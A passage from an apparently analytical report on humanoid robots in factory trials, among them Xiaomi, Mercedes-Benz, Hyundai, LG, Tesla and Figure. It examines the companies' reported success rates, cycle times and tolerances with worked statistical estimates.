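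The article gives a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. At 25 seconds per attempt, one robot would need about 87 days of uninterrupted work. Several robots could do it sooner, but the article gives neither the number of robots nor the number of attempts. It calls the work so far a trial run.

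AgiBot also has an agreement with Lens Technology, a Chinese supplier of phone parts, to put dozens of G2 robots on phone-testing lines. As with tablets, the robots would load and unload test stations, not assemble the phones. This would bring the G2 closer to Samsung's main product, though Lens has published plans but no long-term results.

### Why a test fixture is easier than a connector

A fixture's designer can allow for the robot's errors by making the opening wider than the tablet, with sloping sides that guide it down. A 500-gram tablet then settles under its own weight, about 5 newtons. In the earlier phone example, the plug had to be within 0.2 mm of its socket and needed an even push of 15 newtons. A larger socket would take space from other parts of the phone.

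Large parts are also easier to line up by camera. If the camera misjudges the two ends of a 250 mm tablet by half a millimetre each, in opposite directions, the robot's estimate of the angle is wrong by about 0.2 degrees. The same mistake with a 6.5 mm plug gives an error of almost nine degrees, about five times what the socket in the example could tolerate. A gripper also hides much less of a tablet than of a plug from the camera.

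If the fixture has its own clamp or moving contacts, it can make the electrical connection after the robot lets go. AgiBot hasn't disclosed whether Longcheer's fixtures work this way. Either way, the test usually won't start if the tablet is badly seated, and the robot can lift it out and try again. A half-seated phone connector, by contrast, may pass its test.

A robot handling a cable also has to track the cable's free end as it moves. AgiBot's success rate at loading fixtures is therefore a poor predictor of how well its robot, or Samsung's, would fit ribbon connectors.

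### Crates at Siemens in Erlangen

At its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, Siemens gave a humanoid a job with even more room for error. The HMND 01 Alpha, from the British company Humanoid, has two arms on a wheeled base. During a two-week trial, it took plastic crates from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down where workers could collect them, but it did not assemble any electronics.

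Siemens (2026) reports 60 crates an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. It does not describe the gripper or state a placement tolerance. A crate placed a centimetre off would normally still travel along the conveyor, so moving crates probably allows at least ten times as much placement error as loading a tablet.

At one crate a minute, a 90% success rate would mean six failures an hour, or 48 in eight hours. Eight hours of uptime also does not necessarily mean eight hours of unaided work. The Robot Report's *Humanoid and Siemens proof of concept shows the way to industrial deployments* (2026) includes a target that Siemens' release omits, to work autonomously for more than 30 minutes without a break. The robot met it, but would move only about 30 crates in half an hour at this pace.

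A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of moving 30 crates in a row without a failure. The HMND 01 may have done better than 90%, or it may have recovered from some failures by itself. The partners measured "overall" and "autonomous" success separately, which suggests that people helped with some moves. Both rates were above 90%, but neither company has published the exact numbers.

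The Robot Report's article dates from January, so Siemens' April announcement did not mark a new round of tests. The companies were open to a wider rollout, but a robot that may fail several times an hour would need a worker nearby.

### Foxconn's humanoids in Houston

Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, has a goal closer to Samsung's. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) reported that the company announced in October 2025 that humanoids would work at its Texas plant, which makes AI servers for Nvidia. Foxconn and Nvidia had aimed to deploy them in the first quarter of 2026. In May 2025, according to TrendForce, Foxconn demonstrated humanoids handling items, plugging in cables and doing assembly work.

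In spring 2026, Wei-Jiun Lee, a senior robotics engineer at Foxconn, said the company would put "fewer than 10" robots on a server line in mid-April, according to Tuddenham and Sahota (2026) in *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*. The robots Foxconn showed at Nvidia's conference that spring had wheeled bases and fixed grippers, which the company plans to swap for other tools depending on the task. They moved parts and materials and fastened screws. The listed tasks did not include plugging in cables, and Lee had no timeline for harder work.

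Driving a screw takes more precision than moving a crate. The tip of the screwdriver has to enter a recess a few millimetres wide and stay in line with the screw as it turns. But a robot can manage this with a powered screwdriver and a simple gripper, because the tool does the turning. Foxconn has not published the screw size or its robots' accuracy.

By early December 2026, Foxconn had not published a success rate, a cycle time or the number of robots working in Houston, and it is unclear whether the robots started in April as planned. Leo Guo, general manager of its robotics business, said the company would still need to collect data after deployment, so part of the robots' job may be to record training data.

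Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, discussed robots in the company's factories in a speech on 17 June. Assembling complete systems still needs a technical breakthrough, according to the headline of DIGITIMES' *劉揚偉談工廠機器人應用三層次 系統組裝待技術突破* (2026). If that applies to servers, it applies at least as much to phones, which have smaller parts and less room for a robot's fingers.

Foxconn is still investing in humanoids. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn deepens humanoid robotics bet with US$9 million stake in Agility-linked SPAC*, reports that the company invested in July in a listed shell company linked to the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics. But robots received less coverage at Foxconn's annual technology day in 2026 than the year before, and Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, writes that the company looked beyond two-legged robots to industrial and medical ones.

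## Rival robots in car plants: Xiaomi, Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai's Atlas

Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes electric cars and competes with Samsung in phones, has tried humanoids on parts much smaller than tablets or crates. On 2 March 2026 it announced that its robots had loaded nuts at its car factory for three hours with a success rate of 90.2%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 98% by July.

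### Loading nuts at Xiaomi

The robots worked autonomously at the station, which is in the factory's die-casting workshop, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*. The nuts are self-tapping, so they form their own thread as they turn. According to Assembly Magazine, the robots took nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them on a positioning fixture for tightening. With this setup, a robot doesn't have to search a bin for loose parts or tighten the nuts, but it does have to move each nut a short distance and put it in exactly the right place.

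Particle News' *Xiaomi's humanoid robot completes 3-hour autonomous trial on auto line* lists four difficulties that Xiaomi identified: alignment with the locating pins, variations in the splines inside the nuts, an inconsistent grip and magnetic forces. Splines are ridges and grooves that run parallel to the nut's axis. If they have to mesh with a pin, the robot must rotate the nut correctly as well as position it. With 12 evenly spaced grooves, for example, the nut would fit every 30 degrees, so the robot would never have to turn it by more than 15 degrees. A nut that tilts slightly in the robot's fingers arrives at the pin tilted, and a magnetic pull can shift it just before it touches.

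The software combines a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, with a second model that uses touch to refine the grasp. Particle News reports that Xiaomi trained the system partly by reinforcement learning, the trial and error described earlier for virtual hands. Xiaomi has not named the robot. Assembly Magazine implies that it has two legs, though walking would help little at a station where the feeder and fixture do not move.

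### What three hours can establish

At 76 seconds per cycle, the robot can complete about 142 cycles in three hours. A success rate of 90.2% would mean roughly 128 successes and 14 failures. If the robot repeated the run under the same conditions, chance alone could easily change the number of failures by several. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is between about 84% and 94%. Over an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles, the lower rate would produce about 61 failures and the higher rate about 23.

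There may have been more attempts. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that two humanoids worked for the three hours, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*. If each completed 142 cycles, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%. But Lu described the result more loosely, as about 90% of the assigned work, which included moving materials as well as installing nuts.

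ChinaEVHome reports that the 90.2% success rate is for simultaneous installation on both sides of the station. If a cycle counted as a success only when both sides were right, and the two sides failed independently, each side succeeded about 95% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). If Xiaomi counted each nut separately, fewer than 90.2% of cycles were fully correct.

The improvement by July is probably real, even if the second test also had only 142 cycles. A 98% success rate would then mean about three failures, and a drop from 14 to three would be unlikely by chance. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 94% to more than 99%. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi did not make clear how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error, or whether it accounted for rework and human help.

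Xiaomi also gave no cycle time with the July figure, as Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out. The factory finishes a car every 76 seconds, and Lu called keeping up with that pace the biggest challenge. A robot allowed, say, 90 seconds can move more carefully and try again more often, so the two success rates are comparable only if the pace stayed the same.

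### One point below human workers

Xiaomi claims that 98% is one percentage point below its human workers' rate, which puts people at about 99%. TechNode calls the human figure a "qualification rate", presumably the share of work that passes inspection.

A one-point gap is hard to measure. In 142 cycles, a person would fail once or twice on average and the robot about three times. To have a good chance of distinguishing 98% from 99%, a test needs about 2,300 cycles each from the person and the robot, or about 49 hours each at this pace. Xiaomi may well have that much data for its workers, who do the job every day, but it has not published a count for the robot.

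The human figure is also far below the 99.99% that Hauser says factories demand. Both can be right, because a worker who drops a nut or sets it down crooked usually notices and fixes it. The faults that reach the next station depend on two rates, how often the worker or robot fails and how often it misses the failure:

faults passed on = failure rate × share of failures missed

| Who does the work | Success at the first try | Failures noticed and corrected | Faults passed on |
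| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 99% | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Robot | 98% | 99.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Robot | 98% | 90% | 1 in 500 |
| Robot | 99.9% | none | 1 in 1,000 |

The percentages for corrected failures are illustrative. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time and almost always detects its mistakes passes on a tenth as many faults as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and detects none. Mistakes may be easy to detect at the nut station, because a tightening machine that records torque can reveal a missing or crooked nut. The half-seated phone connector described earlier is much harder to catch because it can pass its test.

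Even when a failure is noticed, a person may still have to come and fix it. At a 98% success rate, the robot would fail seven or eight times a shift. If each fix took two minutes, the robot would need about 15 minutes of help, so one worker could look after perhaps 20 robots, allowing for walking and for calls that coincide. At 90.2%, it would need about 74 minutes, and one worker could manage about five robots. Improving from 90% to 98% may therefore affect the factory's costs more than closing the last percentage point between the robot and a person.

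Each stop also delays the line. Two minutes is longer than one cycle, so the station would need a couple of finished parts in reserve to keep the next station supplied. Hauser's standard makes the most sense for work with no such reserve, with nobody nearby, or with faults that stay hidden until the product is finished.

Xiaomi cut the failure rate from 9.8% to 2% in four months. If it could repeat that roughly fivefold reduction every four months, the robot would reach a 99.99% success rate around August 2027. At that rate, one robot on this cycle would fail about once every 26 shifts. However, progress usually slows because engineers fix the common causes of failure first, and the remaining ones occur too rarely to study quickly.

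### Panels and folding bins

In July Xiaomi also reported 90% success rates for two new tasks, sorting centre-console side panels and folding parts bins for reuse. It described the panel sorting as the first long, continuous humanoid work on flexible workpieces in a car factory. Humanoid Guide finds the claim specific and useful, if someone can substantiate it independently.

The robots do worse at both tasks than at the nut station, even though the parts are bigger and the tasks probably allow more error. A panel held at one edge can bend, though much less than a loose cable, so its far edge may not be where the robot expects it. To fold a bin, the robot has to push the walls in the right order and in line with their hinges. The nut, by contrast, is rigid and always comes from the same feeder.

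Practice probably matters too. The nut task was also at about 90% when Xiaomi first reported it, and reached 98% after four more months of work. The model behind a robot may be general, but so far the good results have come from individual stations. Christa reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model trained on 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 scenarios, succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

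eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* concludes that the figures show progress but also how far humanoids are from working alongside conventional machines at scale. That seems fair, although for the nut station the comparison with conventional machines is harsher than the one with people. A feeder already presents the nuts one by one, so a fixed arm with a special gripper could probably do the job. Xiaomi has not explained why it chose a humanoid there, but a station with few surprises is a sensible place to start.

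### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new robot-control model from Google DeepMind on 10 November. The company had tested it on Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robot picked loose metal brackets and placed them in containers with a 96% success rate. The original Apollo walks on two legs, but accounts of this trial cover only Apollo 2's arms and hands.

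Cars with different equipment follow each other down the line, and each needs its own set of parts. Factories call gathering these sets kitting. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 worked autonomously on active production lines, taking brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them. The Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

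Unlike the robot at Xiaomi's nut station, this one had no feeder. Brackets in a bin lie at any angle, hook into each other and reflect light, so finding one and pulling it free is probably harder than putting it down. The robot must also pick the right bracket, because one for the wrong car can go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit it, whereas a dropped bracket leaves the container visibly short of a part.

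凤凰网 notes that neither Google DeepMind nor its partners disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the line's cycle time. The uncertainty in the 96% success rate depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true rate could be as low as 80%, with 95% confidence. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would be between about 95% and 97%.

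It is also unclear whether an attempt means one bracket or a complete container. If each container holds ten brackets, a 96% success rate per bracket would mean that the robot fills only about two thirds of the containers without an error (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), which would be an early research result. A 96% rate per container would mean that it places each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time, which would be better than Xiaomi's 98%, on parts that start in a less orderly arrangement.

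Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training improved the model considerably and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The small reported drop is encouraging because new lighting, worn bins and passing workers often disrupt the performance of a robot trained in a laboratory. But Cardenas's company sells the robot, and he gave no figures for the drop.

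Part of the training came from another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, which builds a virtual copy of a scene from camera images and generates thousands of variations for practice. It also analyzes recordings of failed attempts and identifies possible causes, which engineers can test in simulation and on the robot. The simulated practice should help more with new bin positions and lighting than with contact forces, which are harder to simulate.

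### Five fingers compared with two

The robots in the two plants probably used the five-fingered Sharpa Wave hand, the type used in the T-Rex experiments. Gasgoo and 智东西 list Apollo 2 with this hand among the robots the new model can control. Gasgoo also mentions dexterous hands in the plants, but neither outlet identifies the hand that picked the brackets.

In July, Google DeepMind had shown the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, controlling that hand on Apollo 2, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). Apollo screwed in a lightbulb in 36% of attempts but unscrewed one in 92%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a task with a resealable plastic bag in 40%.

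The gap between the two bulb tasks makes sense, because a bulb being removed is already in line with the socket. T-Rex also did poorly at screwing one in. Two teams with different software but the same type of hand had trouble with the task Samsung's robot will reportedly perform at CES. Reliably screwing in a bulb without human help would be an achievement for a robot, even though a bulb tolerates much larger errors than a phone part.

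Gemini Robotics 2 did better with simpler hardware. On a Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers, it succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertion tasks and 78.9% of tests that involved sorting varied tools into kits. These results show that a machine can insert parts fairly well without five fingers if the part starts in a suitable position or the arm can turn it. Because the two robots did different tasks, the comparison does not prove that a gripper is better at any particular job.

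Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on several other tasks in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 lists some of the results. The success rate for picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, and for closing the lid of a toolbox from 0% to 93%. The rate rose from 0% to 70% for untying a ribbon, to 62% for hanging up a cardigan and to 40% for folding trousers. Success rates were again lowest for soft objects. The model was 20% to 30% faster overall than its predecessors, and speed matters as much as the success rate on a production line.

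### Atlas and Hyundai's plant in Georgia

Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of its electric Atlas at CES 2026, a year before Samsung's expected debut. Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics makes the two-legged robot and lists it at 1.9 metres and 90 kg, with 56 degrees of freedom in total. Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly and carry 30 kg for longer. Like Samsung's robot, it is supposed to change its own batteries.

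Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028. The robot will start with parts sequencing, or arranging parts in the order that cars come down the line, much like the work in the Mercedes-Benz trial. It is due to assemble components by 2030 and take on heavier or more complex work after that. Hyundai wants to prove the safety and quality benefits of each task first. Samsung's deadline for its AI-driven factories is also 2030, which suggests that both companies, despite their very different robots, expect precise work to take several more years.

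Atlas had practised at the Georgia plant before the CES announcement. In October 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* filmed it there sorting roof racks without human control. The footage shows that the robot could do the job, but not how often it succeeds. Hyundai did not include a success rate or cycle time in its plans for 2028.

Boston Dynamics describes Atlas's hands as human-sized, with tactile sensing. An earlier electric Atlas, whose training the company explained in 2025, had grippers with seven degrees of freedom each. Photographs show three fingers, one of which can swing round to act as a thumb. A hand with rigid fingers needs nine joints to control an object fully within its grasp, two more than this gripper had. The gripper could still hold a part firmly in several ways, and the arm or the other hand could turn the part. This is probably a good compromise for roof racks and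 most other car parts, because fewer joints make a hand stronger and tougher.

Lifting strength is of little use for small parts and can even make them harder to handle. If each arm carries half of a 30 kg load half a metre from the shoulder, the shoulder needs about 75 newton-metres of torque. If its torque sensor is off by 1% of that, the robot's estimate of the force at the hand is off by 1.5 newtons, which is as much force as the robot in the phone example used to feel for its socket. Atlas would have to rely on its tactile sensors or a sensor at the wrist for such a task.

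Boston Dynamics allocated all its planned 2026 deliveries of Atlas to Hyundai's new robot training centre and Google DeepMind. Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced at CES that they would combine Atlas with Gemini Robotics models. Google DeepMind may therefore be able to use what it learns from sorting brackets with Apollo 2 to improve Atlas, though a model trained on a five-fingered hand needs further training before it can control a different hand.

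### How demanding the tasks are

The companies have published few dimensions for these parts, so the weights and tolerances below are rough estimates. The last row repeats the illustrative phone example.

| Task | Part | Room for error in placing it | Cycle time | Reported success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts | rigid, tens of grams | less than 1 mm | 76 s in March | 98% in July |
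| Xiaomi, sorting console panels | flexible, under 1 kg | about 1 cm | not published | 90% |
| Mercedes-Benz, sorting brackets | rigid, under 1 kg | 1 cm or more | not published | 96% |
| Hyundai, sorting roof racks | long, several kg | several cm | not published | not published |
| Fitting a phone's ribbon connector | under 1 g, on a flexible ribbon | 0.2 mm | 9.6 s | none |

Xiaomi's nut station is the closest to precise manipulation, since a nut that misses its pin by a millimetre or two does not go on. But the robot has 76 seconds per cycle, about eight times the 9.6 seconds in the phone example. If one try takes 30 seconds, the robot still has time for another. A robot with 9.6 seconds would have to finish each try in less than five seconds to fit in two.

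Sorting brackets or roof racks demands much less accuracy at the end of the movement, but small errors in angle matter more with a long part. If the robot misjudges the angle of a 1.5-metre roof rail by one degree, each end is 13 mm out of place, enough to hit the side of a narrow rack. A heavy part is also harder to stop, so the robot has to slow down earlier.

Car assembly has tighter tolerances than sorting. An 8 mm bolt commonly goes through a 9 mm hole, which leaves 0.5 mm on each side, close to the 0.4 mm in the peg test described earlier. If Hyundai gives Atlas such work by 2030, the company will face some of the same alignment and contact-force problems as Samsung, but its parts will be easier to see and grip and much harder to break.

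## LG's CLOiD, Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots

LG, Tesla and the Californian company Figure have all given their humanoids five-fingered hands, as Samsung reportedly has. LG designed its robot for homes and began testing it in a factory in August 2026. Tesla is still struggling to make hands that last. Figure has published totals from months of work at a BMW plant, but not a success rate.

### CLOiD's hands

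LG Electronics (2026) introduced CLOiD in January as a home robot. It was due to fetch milk, put a croissant in an oven and fold laundry at CES 2026. It had a wheeled base and a torso that tilted to let it reach down to knee height. Each arm had seven degrees of freedom, one more than the minimum needed to set the hand's position and orientation, so the elbow could move around an obstacle while the hand stayed still.

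LG describes the five fingers on each of CLOiD's hands as "independently actuated", but doesn't give the number of joints or the type of drive. Five motors per hand would meet that description, while Samsung's robot reportedly has 20 in each hand.

Jeon Hye-jeong, a researcher at LG's AI laboratory, said at a seminar in September that LG chose five fingers because it had concluded that detailed work in a home requires a hand modelled on a person's (권, 2026, *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*). Jeon also said LG was developing a five-fingered hand with tactile sensing with its affiliate LG Innotek. That hand was still in development a month after the factory tests began, so the robots in those tests may not have it.

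Jeon said LG also learned how important it is to control heat when its robot folded towels repeatedly at CES. Heat builds up over time, so a short demonstration is little evidence of how a robot would perform over a full shift.

LG is developing its own actuators, called AXIUM, from its appliance motors, much as Samsung reportedly is. LG makes more than 40 million motors a year, according to 박 (2026), in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*. Samsung's experience with appliance motors therefore gives it little advantage over LG.

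### From the home to the factory

By June LG had decided to send CLOiD to factories before homes. ETNews reported that home robots must be more refined and face more regulation, and that LG wanted to collect data from real work in the meantime. Jeon called the home a much harder environment because a child or pet may suddenly run past.

LG now plans to prove its robots in its own factories, then move on to other companies' plants, logistics, commercial spaces and finally homes. Samsung has planned from the start to move from factories to homes, so the two companies' routes are now similar. But LG is starting with a robot it designed for kitchens and laundry rooms, while Samsung reportedly designed its robot's hands for factory work.

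### The trials in Tennessee

LG has been testing CLOiD since August at its washing machine and dryer plant in Clarksville, Tennessee, where the robot carries the machines' top panels and sorts and stacks components (Nam, 2026, *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot at CES 2027*). An earlier article, *LG Electronics' Tennessee plant tops 10 mil. units in cumulative production* (Nam, 2026), also mentions aligning and loading drain pumps, which is probably the most precise of these jobs. A pump has an irregular shape and must face the right way, but it is rigid and large enough to hold firmly.

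Neither article gives a success rate, a cycle time or the number of robots. The plant can make 1.55 million washing machines a year. If it runs 16 hours a day for 250 days, it finishes a washing machine every 9.3 seconds on average across all its lines. A robot supplying one of three equal lines would have about 28 seconds per panel.

In November Jeong Dae-hwa, who heads LG's production engineering institute, described a robot that hangs washing-machine top panels on the moving hooks of a paint line. It learned the job from people who steered it through the movements. This robot is probably not CLOiD. 권 (2026), in *LG전자, 세탁기 공정에 피지컬 AI 적용…"종착점은 자율공장"*, doesn't identify it as CLOiD and reports that LG was still preparing tests in which CLOiD would pick up bags and similar items in a factory.

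Hanging a panel on a moving hook requires timing as well as accuracy. If the hook moves at 50 mm per second and the robot's estimate of the hook's position is a tenth of a second old, the robot aims 5 mm behind the hook. The robot can correct for this by predicting the hook's movement, provided the line runs at a steady speed.

Jeong also argued against using humanoids for some of this work. LG develops its industrial robots by combining the functions a job needs rather than copying the human body. One example is an arm on a mobile base that finds and collects bags of waste. Jeong said automating a combination of jobs, such as loading parts and clearing empty boxes, used to cost several hundred million won but now costs 60 to 70 million won (roughly $41,000 to $48,000). LG aims to have a robot doing a new task within a week.

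CLOiD has to compete with cheaper robots that LG also makes. LG's Clarksville plant already has more than 300 industrial robots and an automation rate of 70%, the highest of the company's factories. The remaining manual work is presumably hard to automate, so the plant is a good place to look for jobs that justify using a humanoid.

### CLOiD on two legs

LG announced in August that it was developing a two-legged humanoid built on Nvidia's Isaac GR00T, a model for training humanoids (LG, 2026). It will present the two-legged CLOiD in Las Vegas on 5 January, the day before CES opens. Nam's sources said LG was developing three versions in different sizes, and Nam expects the hands to be more dexterous. LG has not confirmed those details.

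In January LG said it put CLOiD on wheels for stability, safety and cost. The wheeled base keeps the robot's center of gravity low, so it is less likely to tip over if a child, a pet or a worker with a cart bumps into it. If CLOiD had legs, it would have to keep its balance while holding a pump in position.

As of August, LG planned to test the wheeled version in Tennessee, so any results would only partly apply to the new robot. 박 reports that LG will probably show CLOiD at work in the plant after CES.

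### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla's two-legged robot, Optimus, is limited by its hands. On Tesla's earnings call in October, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware and said the reliability of custom gears was still a concern. Elon Musk, the chief executive, agreed that the hand was the main issue, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

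Musk said that the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that a robot can't heal the way human skin does. Soft material spreads around a part and improves the grip, but it usually wears faster than hard material. Uneven wear also reduces accuracy. If one of two opposing fingertips loses 0.5 mm more than the other, the part they hold ends up 0.25 mm off centre. That exceeds the 0.2 mm allowance for the phone connector described earlier, so the robot would have to measure the shift and correct for it.

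Musk also said the robot must not wear out after a month of use. At 3,000 grasps a shift and three shifts a day, a hand would make about 270,000 grasps in a month. Honda's hand completed more than 450,000 test cycles, so a hand can last more than a month, at least under test conditions.

In late 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, driven by motors in the forearm that pull cables. Earlier reports attributed this type of mechanism, called a tendon drive, to Samsung. Parts of Optimus's design were still changing in October 2026, so the hands now in production may differ. Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) reports that images of a gold-and-black third-generation Optimus leaked before Tesla had unveiled it, but pictures of the outside are weak evidence of how the fingers work.

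Mass-producing the hands is a separate problem. In September, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised production roughly tenfold in recent months but could not yet make the robots reliably at scale. Its production lines were having trouble with the hands and with automated equipment. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats that report without adding independent evidence. Tesla's remarks in October are much better confirmation, because the company had little to gain from admitting the problem.

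Complex hands are hard to make in bulk because each contains many parts that can be defective. Suppose a hand has 20 gear units and 1% of such units are defective. As with the 20-step job earlier, only 82% of hands would have no defective units, and only 67% of robots with two such hands would have none. For 99% of robots to have no defective gear units, the defect rate could be no higher than about one unit in 4,000. The same arithmetic applies to Samsung's 40 hand motors, though its experience with phone hinges could help.

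### What Optimus is supposed to do

Tesla has started early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, where it used to build two car models. It has installed most of a line meant to produce a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate. At full speed, the line would need about 40,000 hands a week. Tesla has also begun building a second, larger robot factory in Austin, Texas, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

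At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) points out that nearly everything announced there was a target, not something Tesla had delivered. Tesla aims to supply the first outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or round the clock, which don't necessarily require precise manipulation.

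Before that, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Customers' cars supply Tesla with driving data, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. 10,000 robots practising eight hours a day would produce 80,000 hours of data daily, and within a week would pass LG's target of about 500,000 hours. Unlike video of people, these recordings could include motor currents and finger forces.

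However, the plan depends on the hand, which Tesla has found the hardest part to make. Robots can practise for thousands of hours only if their hands last, and a major change to the hand would make some of the recordings less useful. Tesla may have to choose between starting early with a hand it expects to replace and waiting for a better one.

### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of Figure 02, a two-legged robot, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3s.

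At three parts per load, 90,000 parts is 30,000 loads, or one per car. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays. Figure also mentions six months of daily running, so the other five months probably went to setup and testing. The hours are consistent with one robot working at a time, though several may have taken turns.

Figure estimates that the robot took 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles, or about 40 steps and 11 metres per load. A fixed arm could not have reached racks that far apart without a track or a conveyor, so legs or wheels were useful here.

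Figure set three targets for the work, but published results for none of them. The totals allow an estimate for one.

| Measure | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per load of three parts | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | about 150 seconds of running time on average |
| Loads with all three parts placed correctly | more than 99% per shift | not published |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | none per shift | not published |

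At an average of 150 seconds, the robot handled only 56% of the parts it would have handled at the target pace in the same hours. This does not prove that the robot was too slow, because the running time may include waiting for the welding station or slower work early in the deployment.

At an average of 240 loads a shift, a 99% success rate would mean two or three incorrect loads a day. All three parts in a load must be right, so the robot would have to place each one correctly about 99.7% of the time. It had two seconds to place the parts within 5 mm. The speed is impressive for a walking robot, but the tolerance is 25 times as large as the one for the phone connector.

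Figure reports few hardware failures but gives no number. The forearm failed most often. It had to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space and shed heat, and its circuit board relayed signals to the wrist motors through cables that moved with the arm. In the next model, Figure removed the board and those cables and connected each motor controller directly to the main computer. Samsung faces a similar problem, because power, signals or tendons for 20 motors per hand have to pass through or around a moving wrist. Putting every motor and controller in the hand would still require power to cross the wrist.

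In April 2025, before Figure published these totals, Del Rey (2025) asked whether the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, was exaggerating its work with BMW. BMW Group (2026) has since confirmed that the robot supported production of more than 30,000 cars, though it gives the period as ten months rather than 11. This makes the scale of the deployment credible, but the success rate and the number of times people had to help are still missing.

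### Figure 03's hands and its new job

Figure has retired that robot. Its successor, Figure 03, came out in October 2025 and was still the company's current model on 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure 03 has softer fingertips that touch more of an object's surface, and a camera in each palm that can show the object when the arm or a shelf blocks the view from the head.

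Figure developed its own tactile sensors because it found that existing ones could not withstand real use. It says each fingertip can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, about 0.03 newtons. The robot in the phone example used 50 times that force, 1.5 newtons, to feel for the socket, so the sensor should easily detect that contact.

A sensor that can detect a very light touch may not accurately measure a small change in force during a firm grip. If a fingertip is pressing on a plug with 5 newtons and its reading drifts by 2%, the error is 0.1 newtons, more than three times the lightest touch it can detect. Figure has not published the sensor's accuracy under load, or test results for its claim that the robot can recognise when an object is about to slip.

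In June 2026, Figure 03 began sequencing parts at Spartanburg, the same kind of work that Hyundai plans for Atlas. It picks unsorted parts from large containers, puts them in the right slots of a trolley and pulls the trolley away. This is harder for the robot's vision than loading sheet metal was, because the parts may have shifted or may cover each other. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* adds that some of the parts have thin walls, so the hand has to hold them gently and then grip a heavy metal trolley.

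Figure calls this a first demonstration and gives no hours, number of parts or success rate. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson says the aim for now is to validate the use and gain experience, not to announce how many robots BMW might deploy. Figure's robot works for four to five hours before it needs to charge, and a second robot can take over while it charges. Samsung's robot will reportedly swap its batteries instead.

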